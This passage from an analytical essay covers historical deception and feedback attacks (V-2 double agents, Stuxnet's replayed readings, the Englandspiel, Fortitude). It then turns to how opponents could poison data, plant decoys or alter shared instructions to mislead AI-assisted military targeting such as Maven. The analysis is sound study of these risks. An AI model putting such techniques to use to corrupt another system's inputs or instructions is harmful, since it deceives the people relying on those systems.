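The mean moved 11.6 km in three weeks, about 2.4 miles a week, which is close to Masterman's figure. The standard error of that shift is about 4 km, so chance alone would rarely produce one this large in a period chosen at random. The median, which a few stray rockets can't move much, also ended well to the east.

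But Masterman didn't choose the period at random. Aygin and colleagues report that the average moved just as far in other directions at other times, so someone looking back over nearly seven months could expect to find a month with a large shift. The strikes in the log also became more scattered. Their east–west standard deviation grew from about 17 km in the first week to 27 km in the last, which a change of aim wouldn't explain. Five rockets fell in the sea in the last week and none in the first. Excluding those five reduces the shift to about 6.6 km, or roughly two standard errors.

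The average probably did move, but that is weak evidence that the agents caused the shift. Walter Dornberger, who led the V-2's development, wrote that most intelligence arrived too late to help correct the aim. If so, k was close to zero, and the agents' reports made little difference.

Aygin and colleagues also mention the possibility that the deception worked from the first V-2 to the last. Under the correction model, agents who hid an error of five to eight miles (8 to 13 km) would eventually have kept the aim about that far short, and the London cluster was centered about 10 km from Tower Bridge, on the side facing The Hague. But a rocket that tended to fall short for technical reasons would have produced the same pattern. Aygin and colleagues think continuous success is unlikely, partly because Masterman himself claimed the effect mainly for January and February.

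*The Long-Range Rocket*, a chapter of the British official history, puts the aiming point about a thousand yards east of Waterloo Station instead of at Tower Bridge. Measured from there, the London cluster would be only slightly farther off target.

Estimates of the lives saved by the deception also rest on the unproven assumption that it caused the rockets' error. A historian of MI5 suggests that without the deception the V-2s would have killed another 1,300 people and injured 10,000. Masterman cites a scientist who calculated how many more people would have died if the rockets' average point of impact had been five miles farther west each week. The scientist knew nothing about the double agents and assumed that the Germans had simply miscalculated. The calculation gives an estimate of the lives saved by the rockets' error, but it doesn't show how much of that error the agents caused.

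### Minefields that didn't exist

Masterman's account of a naval deception gives clearer evidence that it affected German decisions. In early 1945, the British wanted to keep German submarines out of certain waters but didn't have enough mines to do it. Tate, a double agent who claimed to have a friend on a minelaying ship, reported many imaginary minefields to the Germans.

The British made the reports believable by giving false causes for real losses. When a submarine had sunk for some other reason, Tate reported that a mine had sunk it before the Germans knew the details. Later news of survivors confirmed the loss, which raised the Germans' opinion of Tate's friend. Then a submarine hit a real mine in the general area of the imaginary minefields, and its crew had to sink it.

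Germany closed 3,600 square miles of sea to its submarines. This was an explicit order, unlike a shift in where inaccurate rockets landed on average, and it fit what Tate had reported. But Masterman says nobody can work out the exact benefit. The deception probably protected many ships, but some submarines may have moved from safe waters to dangerous ones, and others may have hunted elsewhere.

### Stuxnet's false readings

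Stuxnet, a malicious program that security researchers discovered in 2010, falsified machine readings. It sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant, which enriched uranium by spinning it as a gas at very high speed. In *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* (2012), Sanger of the *New York Times* reported that the United States and Israel had built Stuxnet. Neither government has officially confirmed this.

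Stuxnet infected the small industrial computers that controlled the equipment. The security company Symantec's *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, 2011) describes how one version changed the speed of the centrifuges by raising their drive frequency from the normal 1,064 cycles a second to 1,410 for a short time and, on a later occasion, cutting it to 2. It waited weeks between attacks so that the failures would look like ordinary breakdowns.

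In *To Kill a Centrifuge*, Langner (2013) explains why the operators' screens looked normal. An earlier version of the attack raised the gas pressure inside the centrifuges. Before doing so, the malware recorded 21 seconds of ordinary sensor readings, then played them back in a loop throughout the attack. The later attack, which changed the centrifuges' speed, used a simpler trick. It suspended the controller's usual program, so the stored speeds stopped updating and the screens continued to show the last normal values.

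In the correction model, the operators received a reported error of zero regardless of the true error, so they had no reason to intervene. In the pressure attack, the automatic safety system relied on the same readings and did not trigger a shutdown. The plant's goal of enriching uranium and everyone's idea of a healthy centrifuge stayed the same.

However, Stuxnet is only partly an attack on feedback. It took over the controllers to cause damage directly and used false readings to hide the damage, so better protection of the controllers would have stopped both. The V-weapon agents never touched a launcher, so they could harm the German campaign only through the Germans' own corrections. Protecting the V-2 launchers would not have stopped the agents from lying about where the rockets landed.

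The usual estimate of the damage is about 1,000 centrifuges. It comes from *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010), which used reports from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors visited the plant. Iran replaced about that many centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. The IAEA's reports also show that the number of centrifuges enriching uranium fell from 4,920 in May 2009 to 3,772 in January 2010.

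Some of those centrifuges would have failed anyway. In *How Digital Detectives Deciphered Stuxnet* (2011), Zetter reports that Iran normally replaced up to 10% of its roughly 8,700 centrifuges each year, and that later estimates suggest it replaced 1,000 to 2,000 within a few months during this period. The normal rate would mean up to about 435 replacements in six months. If Iran replaced 1,000 in that time, ordinary wear could account for more than two-fifths of them. Iran may also have stopped feeding uranium into some working machines for its own reasons, so the fall in active centrifuges may not match the number that broke.

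Estimates of the delay to Iran's nuclear program vary even more. Sanger reported that internal US government estimates were 18 months to two years, but that some experts inside and outside the government doubted this because enrichment had steadily recovered. Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, calls the evidence of Stuxnet's impact circumstantial and inconclusive. Barzashka points out that Iran's capacity to enrich uranium grew while Stuxnet was supposedly doing its damage, and argues that the attack may even have helped Iran in the end by exposing weaknesses it could fix.

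Growing capacity makes a two-year delay harder to believe, but it doesn't prove that Stuxnet failed, because capacity might have grown faster without the attack. The best-supported estimate is that the plant lost about 1,000 centrifuges, some of them to normal wear. That would have been a temporary setback, since the plant could replace them within months.

The false readings may also have done harm that a count of centrifuges doesn't include. Sanger reported that the Iranians came to distrust their instruments so much that they posted people inside the plant to radio back what they saw. This improvised independent measurement could have worked because, as Langner notes, anyone in the hall who took off their ear protection could have heard the centrifuges slow down.

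## Attacks on military command: cutting, capturing and misdirecting it

The Iranian observers at Natanz could check the centrifuges themselves, but they had to report by radio, and an opponent can attack that link too. An army depends on many such links to carry orders down the chain of command and reports back up. Its command and control consists of the people, procedures and communications through which a commander directs forces toward a mission.

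An opponent may cut these links so that orders and reports stop arriving, capture a channel and write the messages itself, or leave the channel alone and misdirect the people who use it. Cutting makes an army less able to pursue its objective, while after a capture or misdirection the army may keep working efficiently for the enemy's benefit.

### Cutting: Iraq in 1991

Iraq occupied Kuwait in August 1990, and a US-led Coalition began bombing Iraqi forces on January 17, 1991. Its air planners thought of Saddam Hussein's government and its communications as a "central nervous system." They reasoned that if bombing disrupted this system, Iraqi forces would react slowly and struggle to coordinate. The Gulf War Air Power Survey (1993), an official study, assessed how well this worked.

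The Iraqi government could reach its army in Kuwait by several routes. Coaxial cables ran along the Tigris and Euphrates rivers, microwave relays duplicated them, and fiber-optic lines followed an oil pipeline south. If an attacker has an 80% chance of cutting each of three independent routes, the chance of cutting all three is 0.8³, or 51%. At least one route therefore survives about half the time, even before repairs.

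The first strikes concentrated on telephone exchanges, transmitters and relay stations. F-117 stealth aircraft hit Baghdad's main exchange on the first and fifth days and wrecked part of its top two floors, where the planners knew the switching equipment was. By the end of the second week, it was increasingly clear that the network had not collapsed. The planners moved on to cable vaults and to bridges in Baghdad that they thought carried fiber-optic lines. Their list of communications targets grew from 56 to 146 over the war.

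Attacking leadership targets in a city also killed civilians. On February 13, two bombs hit a Baghdad bunker that the planners believed was a command post. Iraqi sources said that families were sheltering there and that 200 to 300 civilians died, including more than 100 children. General Schwarzkopf then began reviewing every target in central Baghdad himself, and strikes on leadership targets fell sharply for a week.

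The Coalition made nearly 850 strikes on leadership and communications targets. Just before the ground offensive began on February 24, US military intelligence still listed about 45 of those targets as operational. Iraqi radio broadcasts continued throughout the war, and on February 25 Saddam's order to withdraw apparently reached his troops. The Survey concludes that the bombing had not paralyzed or broken the regime's ability to function before the ground offensive. It adds that nobody could measure the disruption precisely without detailed information from the Iraqi side.

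Baghdad probably lost the capacity to direct a fast-moving battle. How much that mattered depended on what its army was doing. Suppose a headquarters normally exchanges 1,000 messages a day with its divisions, and bombing cuts that to 50. Fifty may be enough for an army in trenches, but far too few for one that has to keep redirecting its tanks.

Press coverage at the time was more confident. *Communications Gone, Iraqis Maneuvered in the Dark*, in the *Los Angeles Times*, describes US Marines waiting for a counterattack on the second day of the ground war, with their left flank exposed. The Iraqis took six hours to launch one, and it was small and misplaced. The article attributes this to the destruction of Iraq's command and control.

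Another possible explanation for those six hours is the sustained air attack on the Iraqi army. War on the Rocks argues that this attack was air power's most decisive contribution, and much of the Survey's evidence supports that view. Iraqi soldiers had come to believe that their tanks attracted air strikes, and many abandoned them. A postwar study of tank engagements found that the Iraqi tanks were typically stationary and not firing. Broken communications can't explain that, because a crew doesn't need orders from Baghdad to shoot at an enemy in front of it.

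Reports may also have failed to reach Iraq's high command for reasons unrelated to bombing. The political system often punished people who brought bad news, so the high command may never have known how badly its army was doing.

Cutting a link also prevents the attacker from listening to it. The Survey points out that cutting every link would not necessarily have helped the Coalition, which could learn from Iraqi signals. The planners hoped damage to the cables would push Iraqi commanders onto radio, which was easier to intercept. The commanders did not switch before the ground war, because they strictly followed security rules against using radio.

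### Capturing: SOE's radio link to the Netherlands

During the Second World War, Britain's Special Operations Executive (SOE) parachuted agents into occupied countries to organize sabotage and resistance. In March 1942, the Abwehr, Germany's military intelligence service, took over SOE's radio link to the Netherlands and used it for about two years in an operation known as the Englandspiel, or "England game."

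Two SOE agents, Huub Lauwers and Thijs Taconis, had landed in November 1941. According to the Dutch history site englandspiel.eu, an informer named Ridderhof reported their arrival to Hermann Giskes, who ran Abwehr counterintelligence in the Netherlands. Giskes didn't believe him at first and told him to go to the North Pole, which gave the German operation its name, Nordpol. Ridderhof won the trust of one of the agents' contacts by passing on information that Giskes could spare. Meanwhile, German monitors recorded Lauwers's messages, and in February 1942 a code specialist named May worked out their coding system.

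SOE had taken over that system from MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service. TracesOfWar's *England game* dates the start of the affair to August 31, 1941, when German police arrested Hans Zomer, a radio operator who had parachuted in with an MI6 agent. Zomer had kept some old messages in both coded and decoded form. Such pairs are very useful to a codebreaker, so MI6's carelessness may have exposed SOE's messages.

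The Germans arrested Lauwers on March 6, 1942, and persuaded him to keep transmitting. SOE operators had to include deliberate errors, called security checks, in every genuine message. Lauwers left out both of his to warn London, but London carried on as before, and the Germans used the link to ask for more weapons and agents. The *New York Times* (1946) reported that the Germans had seized forty agents who parachuted in, though later counts are higher. Some agents took poison rather than face torture.

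### Why London disregarded the missing checks

Many accounts blame Charles Blizard, the head of SOE's Dutch section, for dismissing a missing security check. The history newsletter heroespath argues that the whole system was at fault. Messages reached SOE's officers after two radio hops and at least one round of coding and decoding, so errors were normal. SOE had taught its officers to forgive small irregularities, and it had explained the checks differently to the operators and to the people who received their messages.

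A calculation shows how much a missing check should have worried London despite this. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the enemy controls any given operator. Captured operators leave out their checks 80% of the time, and 5% of free operators leave them out because they misunderstood their instructions. The chance that an operator without checks is a captive is then:

(0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 64%

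If the instructions were so muddled that 30% of free operators left out their checks, the figure drops to 23%, which is still more than twice the original 10% and enough to justify an investigation before anyone else boarded a plane. But further messages without checks would have added little evidence, because an operator who misunderstood the system would have made the same mistake every time.

Operators in the field worked under great pressure and often made coding mistakes that left a message unreadable. Leo Marks, SOE's head of codes, realized that no message from the Netherlands had ever been indecipherable for this reason, according to Malcher's *Dutch Resistance 1941-43*. If one genuine message in ten has such a mistake, the chance of receiving 20 in a row without one is 12%. For 50 messages the chance is 0.5%, and for 100 it is 0.003%, so this evidence, unlike the missing checks,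 became stronger with every message.

Marks published that recollection in 1998, more than fifty years later, so hindsight may have made the suspicion seem stronger than it was. The suspicion also did not stop the operation.

SOE had reasons not to look too closely. The Royal Air Force saw flights for SOE as a diversion from bombing Germany, and SOE had few other great successes to justify them. The Dutch section had also discouraged criticism. According to TracesOfWar, three trainee agents who complained about their training and equipment ended up in a penal camp in Scotland. The affair damaged the section's head at the time, and Blizard then replaced him.

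Blackwell's description of a book on the affair leaves open whether London made a mistake or something "more sinister" happened. In the sinister versions, a traitor protected the operation, or Britain knowingly sacrificed its agents to deceive Germany. *Dossier Nordpol* (Wolters, 2003) was still re-examining the case six decades later. Muddled procedures and the organization's need for good news are enough to explain why London ignored the first missing checks. They explain the many months that followed less convincingly, but the scale of the failure isn't evidence of a plot.

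Two of the captured agents escaped in August 1943 and reached Switzerland, where they reported what had happened. The Germans ended the operation in the spring of 1944 with a mocking message to London. The operation left Britain distrustful of the genuine Dutch resistance, which limited what the resistance could contribute to the rest of the war.

### Capturing: a German regiment that didn't exist

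Soviet intelligence ran a similar operation, called Berezino, against Germany. According to Ridley's *The Secret War Between Hitler and Stalin*, German intelligence in Berlin received a radio message on August 18, 1944, about a large German unit, "a regiment or more," hiding in forests near Berezino in Belarus. The message came from Alexander Demyanov, a Soviet agent whom the Germans believed to be their own.

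Parts of the story were true. Zimmer, writing for Warfare History Network, says that Soviet forces had destroyed a German unit near Minsk and captured its commander, Heinrich Scherhorn, along with 200 soldiers. The Soviets invented the claim that Scherhorn's unit was still free and trying to reach German lines. They knew the Germans already believed that some of their men were stranded in those forests, so they only had to strengthen an existing belief, as in other deceptions that follow Magruder's principle.

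Over about nine months, German aircraft flew 39 sorties to help it, dropping 13 radio sets, 225 packs of supplies and more than two million rubles. The Soviets also captured 25 German agents and intelligence officers. Berlin was suspicious at first. Weapons and Warfare's *Heinrich Gerhard Scherhorn* describes how the Soviets varied the messages to make them more believable. In one, they boasted of a successful attack on a supply column. In others, they asked Berlin to cancel airdrops, saying that enemy troops were approaching. Asking for no supplies would have been a good answer to anyone who suspected a trick to obtain them.

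The totals come from an evaluation by the NKGB, the Soviet security service that ran the operation. Zimmer cites them from Robert Stephan, a former CIA counterintelligence specialist, but the matching figures suggest both accounts rest on the same Soviet count. The count also measures what the Soviets seized, not the effect on the war. Thirty-nine flights in nine months is about one a week. Germany could have used the aircraft and fuel elsewhere, but losing them can't have made much difference to the fighting on the Eastern Front.

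The flights don't prove that the officers in Berlin were convinced, either. Suppose they thought there was only a 20% chance that a unit of 2,000 men was really there. By doing nothing, they would abandon an average of 400 men, which could easily justify risking a few aircrew each week. Requests for rescue sent over a captured channel can therefore work even on people who doubt them.

### Misdirecting: Operation Fortitude

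Before the Normandy landings of June 6, 1944, the Allies left Germany's command system working and tried to mislead the people who ran it. Their deception, Operation Fortitude, had two parts. According to *A Bodyguard of Lies* (2019), an article from Military.com, Fortitude North threatened Norway with a fictitious British army of 250,000 in Scotland. Fortitude South threatened the Pas de Calais, the region around Calais, with a fictitious army group under General George Patton.

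The Allies targeted Germany's estimate of how many troops they had and where they would land. Double agents reported on phantom armies, false radio traffic made those armies seem real, and dummy landing craft filled estuaries in southeast England. The architect Basil Spence oversaw construction of a fake oil terminal at Dover. Weapons and Warfare's *Dummy landing craft* describes how King George VI and General Bernard Montgomery inspected the terminal and the press covered the visit. The Allies could check how well the deception was working by reading decoded German messages.

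The story also had to remain believable after the real invasion began. The Allies therefore presented Normandy as a diversion, as English Heritage explains, and set the imaginary Calais landing for about 45 days after D-Day. A German officer who believed the story would not expect a landing at Calais during those six weeks, so the absence of one gave him no reason to doubt it.

Germany's Fifteenth Army stayed near Calais long after the landings. FAS's *Fortitude South*, an account by US Army intelligence, gives much of the credit to the double agents, especially one code-named Garbo. It says that Field Marshal Gerd von Rundstedt, the German commander in the west, cited Garbo's reports. This shows that the false reports reached him, but he may have cited them because they confirmed what he already thought.

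Germany had its own reasons to guard Calais. Hitler already expected a landing there, it offers the shortest crossing from England, and V-1 launch sites were nearby. German intelligence could also make mistakes without being deceived. In a review of Anthony Cave Brown's *Bodyguard of Lies* (1975), Bowen notes that a spy in the British embassy in Turkey gave Germany genuine documents about the invasion, which German intelligence disbelieved.

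However, the belief that Calais was the most likely landing site can't fully explain why German commanders kept an army there after the Allies had landed elsewhere on D-Day. The commanders also had to believe that the Allies had enough troops left for a second invasion, which the phantom armies led them to believe.

But the Germans may have inflated some of the numbers themselves. Bowen retells Cave Brown's story about Colonel Alexis von Roenne, who estimated Allied strength for the German army. Von Roenne learned that a rival intelligence service, the SD, was halving his figures before passing them on, so he began doubling them. If he believed there were 40 divisions in England, he would report 80, and the SD would cut this back to 40. When the SD stopped halving his figures, headquarters received the doubled ones.

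If the story is true, a false correction inside the German system amplified the Allies' deception. Von Roenne also belonged to the German resistance against Hitler, and Cave Brown suggests that the assistant who proposed doubling the figures may have been a British agent. So the inflated estimates could have come from deception, bureaucratic rivalry, sabotage by insiders or a mixture of these. Bowen warns that Cave Brown's book contains many errors of detail because it relies heavily on secondary sources and interviews conducted long after the events.

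Hitler had also divided control of the armored divisions in the west. Some answered to Field Marshal Erwin Rommel, while others could move only with permission from Hitler's headquarters. This helps explain why Germany reacted slowly in the first hours and days. It explains less well why an army stayed put for weeks, since Hitler had time to move it. Even troops with orders to go to Normandy had trouble getting there, because special forces teams and local resistance groups attacked them on the way.

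Historians have debated how much Fortitude explains beyond other causes. In the forum post *Operation FORTITUDE (D-Day Deception)*, Tidewater recommends a skeptical study by Craig Bickell and asks how anyone could measure success, given that some German units did move. One approach is to count only the extra delay. Suppose ten divisions stayed at Calais for 50 days but would have stayed for 20 days anyway. The deception then accounts for 300 division-days, not 500. Historians can get the 50-day figure from German records but have to guess the 20-day figure.

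Bowen thinks that without the deception the Allies would have lost many more men and probably taken longer to succeed. But he thinks calling it decisive "may be journalistic exaggeration," partly because bad weather had made the Germans less vigilant just before the landings. That seems about right. Fortitude probably lengthened the Fifteenth Army's wait at Calais, but nobody has shown by how much.

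### How long the attacks lasted

| Case | Link attacked | When the victim found out | Evidence of effect | Main rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1991 (cutting) | Cables, exchanges and relays between Baghdad and its army | Immediately | A late and weak counterattack | Bombing had left the army unable or unwilling to fight |
| Englandspiel, 1942–1944 (capturing) | SOE's radio link to its Dutch agents | After about 20 months, when escaped agents reported it | Dozens of agents captured on arrival | For London's blindness, poor procedures or treachery |
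| Berezino, 1944–1945 (capturing) | Radio link to a supposed German unit | Not before Germany's defeat | 39 supply flights and 25 captured agents | Germany had doubts but would not abandon its men |
| Fortitude, 1944 (misdirecting) | German estimates of Allied strength and plans | Too late to move the troops in time | An army that stayed near Calais for weeks | Existing beliefs, and errors in Germany's own intelligence |

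Of the three kinds of attack, capturing lasted longest. London took about 20 months to get a firsthand account of the Englandspiel, and Berezino might have lasted longer than that if the war had continued. The British double agents who misreported the V-weapon strikes were also a captured channel, and Germany had trusted them for years. By contrast, an officer whose telephone goes dead knows immediately that something is wrong and can look for another route.

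A captured channel can last because the victim also relies on it for reports on whether it is working. When SOE dropped an agent, the Germans sent the report of a safe landing. The Soviets likewise told Berlin that its supplies had arrived. The more each victim sent, the more good news it received, so its records showed growing success. SOE's objective was to build an armed resistance, and it appeared to be succeeding by the measures available in London.

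In Fortitude, the Allies had less control over what Germany could learn. A single reconnaissance flight or a genuine spy could have contradicted the double agents, so the Allies had to keep many false sources consistent with one another. But they only needed the German Fifteenth Army to stay where it was, and waiting another week always looked less risky than leaving Calais open to a second invasion.

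In Iraq, it was the attacker that kept investing without knowing whether it was succeeding. Coalition planners could count strikes and photograph damaged buildings, but they couldn't see how well Saddam's orders were getting through. When the network kept working, they added targets. Their counts of destroyed equipment were also unreliable, much like the body count in Vietnam. US Central Command claimed 2,159 tanks in the four-day ground war, while the Survey estimated that 1,245 were destroyed or abandoned in that time. Equipment losses weren't directly decisive anyway, since the Iraqi army never ran out of tanks.

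### Why the famous cases may mislead

These cases are all well known because something dramatic happened, and most comparable failures leave nothing dramatic to report. Suppose intelligence services try 100 captures and deceptions, and 20 succeed. If historians hear about 80% of the successes but only 10% of the failures, they will know of 16 successes and eight failures. The apparent success rate is then 67%, more than three times the true rate of 20%.

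Some failed deceptions may be recorded as successes. If London had realized at once that the Germans had captured its radios, it could have said nothing and sent them worthless supplies and false information, and the Abwehr's files would have described a triumph. An operation's own records are reliable about what it received, such as the Soviet count of cargo packs, but they can't show whether the other side was only pretending to be fooled.

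Fortitude was part of a larger plan called Bodyguard, which according to Bowen had some 36 subordinate plans and scores of related tricks. Among other things, the Allies wanted Germany to believe that their main effort in the spring of 1944 would be in the Balkans and that Russia would not begin its summer offensive before the end of June. Much of this is forgotten, and popular accounts concentrate on Calais.

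This selection also weakens the evidence for Magruder's principle. Planners usually choose a story the enemy is ready to believe, so most of the forgotten failures may have used one too.

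## Deceiving and dividing a military that relies on AI

Fortitude and the Englandspiel deceived officers who personally weighed the reports they received. Armies now give much of this work to AI, so a deceiver may have to fool software, the people who rely on it, or both. In *Artificial Intelligence in War*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020) argue that as armies use more AI, human judgment becomes more valuable and therefore more tempting to attack.

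### Why cheap prediction makes judgment a target

Goldfarb, a business professor, and Lindsay, a political scientist, divide a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. Prediction means filling in missing information, such as whether a blurred shape in a photograph is a tank. Judgment means deciding what outcomes are worth. In the formula for expected value given earlier, prediction supplies the probabilities, P, and judgment supplies the values, V. *Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War*, a shorter version of the argument in The National Interest, explains that AI can predict rain, but a person has to decide whether staying dry is worth carrying an umbrella.

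Machine learning has made prediction easier, which makes the data and judgment that armies combine with predictions more valuable, just as cheaper bread raises the demand for butter. Good data and judgment are hard to get in war, because enemies hide and lie, and because commanders, politicians and allies disagree about their aims. Good data and clear aims give an army an advantage, so its opponents have a reason to attack both.

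Goldfarb and Lindsay sort military tasks by how much data is available and how hard the judgment is:

| | Plentiful data | Sparse or unreliable data |
|---|---|---|
| **Well-defined judgment** | Machines do better (logistics, administration) | Automation is risky (targeting errors) |
| **Difficult judgment** | People and machines work together (intelligence, planning) | People do better (strategy, command) |

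An opponent can try to move a task to a worse part of the table. Planting enough false data leaves an army with few reports it can trust, which moves the task to the right. Stirring up controversy over civilian deaths may turn a simple rule about whom to shoot into a hard choice, which moves the task down. The army is in most danger if it doesn't notice that the task has moved and keeps it automated.

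Goldfarb and Lindsay expect an opponent that can't beat the AI's predictions to respond in three ways. It can use tactics or pursue aims that the AI's training data didn't include. It can poison the data. It can also attack the agreement on aims that holds an army, an alliance or a society together, for instance by presenting targets that are morally difficult to strike.

A small loss of agreement can have a large effect when several parties must all approve a decision. Suppose each military operation needs the consent of five allied governments, and each government independently approves 95% of proposals. About 77% of proposed operations then go ahead. If an opponent's propaganda lowers each government's approval rate to 85%, only about 44% do, even though the alliance's AI is as accurate as before and no single ally has changed its position much.

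### How US forces use AI to choose targets

The main American system is the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence from many sources. Lindsay explains in Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) that Maven's algorithms pick out possible targets from satellite images and other data. Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, helped planners sort this information and set priorities. Al-Monitor (2026) describes a Pentagon demonstration in which Maven started with an observed threat, weighed the forces available to deal with it, and gave the commander a set of options.

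Every US regional command was using Maven by March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). By September it had more than 100,000 users, a Pentagon official said in Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026). CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, reports that a 20-person Army team using Maven did work that took 2,000 people in 2003.

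The United States and Israel began a large air campaign against Iran on February 28, 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior US officials, Maven helped identify the most important targets and choose weapons for them. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the campaign hit more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours and 13,000 in its first month.

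These figures support the first step of the argument, that prediction now takes little human labor. They also show how little attention people might give each prediction. If 20 people had to review 1,000 targets in a 12-hour shift, they could spend about 14 person-minutes on each. A team of 2,000 could spend 24 person-hours on each. The real difference was probably smaller, since planners may have prepared many of the first day's targets before the war.

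The second step, that data become more valuable, has also held up. CSET studied how AI could help with ammunition supply and with planning daily air missions, and found that the main obstacle was getting the data, not writing the software. Much of the data sat in individual units' slides and spreadsheets. The Pentagon can fix this bureaucratic problem, but better file-sharing won't help with data that an enemy hides or falsifies, which concerned Goldfarb and Lindsay more.

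### Whether people still do the judging

The third step, that judgment becomes more valuable, is less secure than it was in 2020. Wider use of AI prediction increases the need for human judgment, but not if AI can also replace that judgment. When Goldfarb and Lindsay wrote, they saw nearly all of AI's impressive achievements as forms of prediction. Goldman and Grossman (2026), in *From Data to Victory*, describe AI agents that pursue goals, make decisions without human input and adapt to new information. Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, argues that using such agents for intelligence analysis and battle management threatens human judgment, and that armies may be unable to prevent this.

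Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, stated the official position in March 2026, as quoted by CSET: "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot." He and Davidovic could both be right, because an officer may approve every strike but choose from a list of targets that software has selected and ranked. Ranking a missile launcher above a radar station requires judging what each is worth and how much risk to civilians is acceptable.

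Those values still come from people, such as the staff who write the system's instructions or the company that trains the model. By Goldfarb and Lindsay's definition, this is human judgment, but fewer people exercise it, and they do so earlier. Goldfarb and Lindsay recognized that a commander who can specify a judgment in advance can apply it to many cases at once, but they expected war to offer few opportunities to do this. Language models probably create more, because they can apply an instruction such as "avoid targets near hospitals" without a programmer defining every term.

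If so, judgment is still worth attacking, but an opponent may need to attack it in far fewer places. Goldfarb and Lindsay imagined judgment spread among many junior personnel, whom an opponent would have to confuse or divide. An opponent who can change one instruction in a shared system could affect thousands of recommendations, just as one change to a labeling guideline can change thousands of labels.

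There is also evidence that machines can't yet take over the hardest judgments. Military Strategy Magazine draws on experiments at the US Army War College to question whether language models are suitable for operational and strategic planning in the near term. Lindsay still emphasized the institutions on which military automation depends in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (Lindsay, 2023), which he wrote after ChatGPT appeared.

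A military and its AI supplier can disagree about aims without an enemy's involvement. Al-Monitor reported in April 2026 that the arrangement to use Claude in Maven was ending because the Pentagon objected to Anthropic's demand that nobody use the model for fully automated strikes or for tracking US citizens. A military that buys its AI from a company has to agree with that company on how it may be used, which gives an opponent one more relationship to strain.

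### Trusting a plan that nobody can check in advance

Someone can check whether AI has correctly identified a tank by looking at the image. But Pfaff (2026) points out in *Fighting with Data*, a study for the US Army War College, that nobody can know in advance whether an AI's forecast of enemy actions or its plan for defeating the enemy is right, and that the result may not settle the question afterward. The best available plan may still fail, and one based on a false pattern in the data may succeed.

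Pfaff borrows a distinction between puzzles and mysteries from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King. A puzzle, such as matching a radio signal to a known transmitter, has a right answer that more data can help find. A mystery, such as what an enemy intends, may have no answer that anyone can confirm in time. A system's good record on puzzles is therefore weak evidence that it can solve mysteries.

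The Cuban missile crisis shows the risk of predicting an adversary's actions from its past behavior. In *Myth of the AI Oracle*, Brenner (2026) recounts that the United States went 38 days without flying U-2 spy planes over Cuba. Without photographs, CIA analysts wrongly concluded that the Soviet Union had not placed offensive missiles there, reasoning that it had never done anything like that before. Brenner, a former head of US counterintelligence policy, thinks a system trained only on historical data would tend to make the same mistake.

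Pfaff proposes judging the whole arrangement of people, software and data by how well it fits its environment. An opponent could distort each of the three measures of fit.

| Measure | What it assesses | How an opponent could distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Representational fit | Whether the system shows the battlefield accurately, in useful detail and with its uncertainty visible | Decoys that both the software and the staff accept as real |
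| Inferential fit | Whether its explanations match the evidence, are consistent and help a commander act | False clues that consistently support the wrong explanation |
| Output and adaptability fit | Whether it supports good decisions and improves with feedback | False reports of results |

One of Pfaff's suggestions for measuring representational fit is the F1 score, a common way to summarize how well a model finds things. It combines precision, the share of flagged objects that are real, with recall, the share of real objects that the model flags:

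F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose an enemy has 20 missile launchers. A model flags 18 of them, plus two trucks by mistake. The enemy then adds decoys, and the model flags 20 of those as well.

| Situation | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the decoys | 90% | 90% | 0.90 |
| With decoys, judged by the truth | 45% | 90% | 0.60 |
| With decoys, judged by staff who also think they are real | 95% | 95% | 0.95 |

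The model has become much worse, but the staff's figures show an improvement. The staff now believe there are 40 launchers and that the model found 38. In the model of V-weapon aiming, the German crews' records likewise improved as their real aim got worse.

Pfaff recognizes that fit depends on feedback and wants staff to recalculate all the measures in each planning cycle. But recalculating more often helps only if some of the feedback comes from a source the opponent doesn't control. The measures are also untested proposals.

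Armies may also fail to keep the records that this kind of learning requires. Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian casualties, asked about a US strike in Iraq that killed a 20-year-old student, Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, in February 2024. A military spokesperson said the United States had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in specific strikes. If so, analysts can't compare errors in strikes that used AI with errors in strikes that didn't. The missing records would also help an opponent who had found a reliable way to fool the AI.

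### Changing the problem in Ukraine and Iran

The drone war in Ukraine shows how quickly an army can make its opponent's defense ineffective. Russian jamming cut the radio links between Ukrainian drones and their operators. Goldman and Grossman describe Ukraine's 2024 response, called "pixel-lock" software. An operator outside the jamming's range marks a target in the drone's camera image. In later frames, the software scores each patch of the image by how likely it is to show the same object, then steers the drone toward the best match. Jamming the radio link no longer stops the final approach because the drone doesn't need the link by then.

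Russia regained an advantage in 2025 by controlling drones through fiber-optic cables, which an opponent can't jam. These episodes support the prediction that opponents will change the problem, but Goldman and Grossman give no hit rates to show how much each change mattered. Neither change involved deceiving the other side's AI.

Deception could still work against pixel-lock by fooling the operator. The software's score measures whether a patch shows the object the operator marked, not whether that object is worth hitting. If the operator marks a dummy tank, better tracking makes the drone more likely to hit the dummy.

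US forces were very good at finding and striking targets in Iran, but this hasn't ended the war. In late November 2026, nearly nine months after the war began, O'Connor reported that Iran was still attacking US forces in the region and the few oil tankers that tried to pass through the Strait of Hormuz. President Trump and Vice President Vance acknowledged that the war had probably contributed to their party's midterm losses. Iran had shifted much of the conflict from military targets to shipping and American public opinion, where finding more targets helps US forces less.

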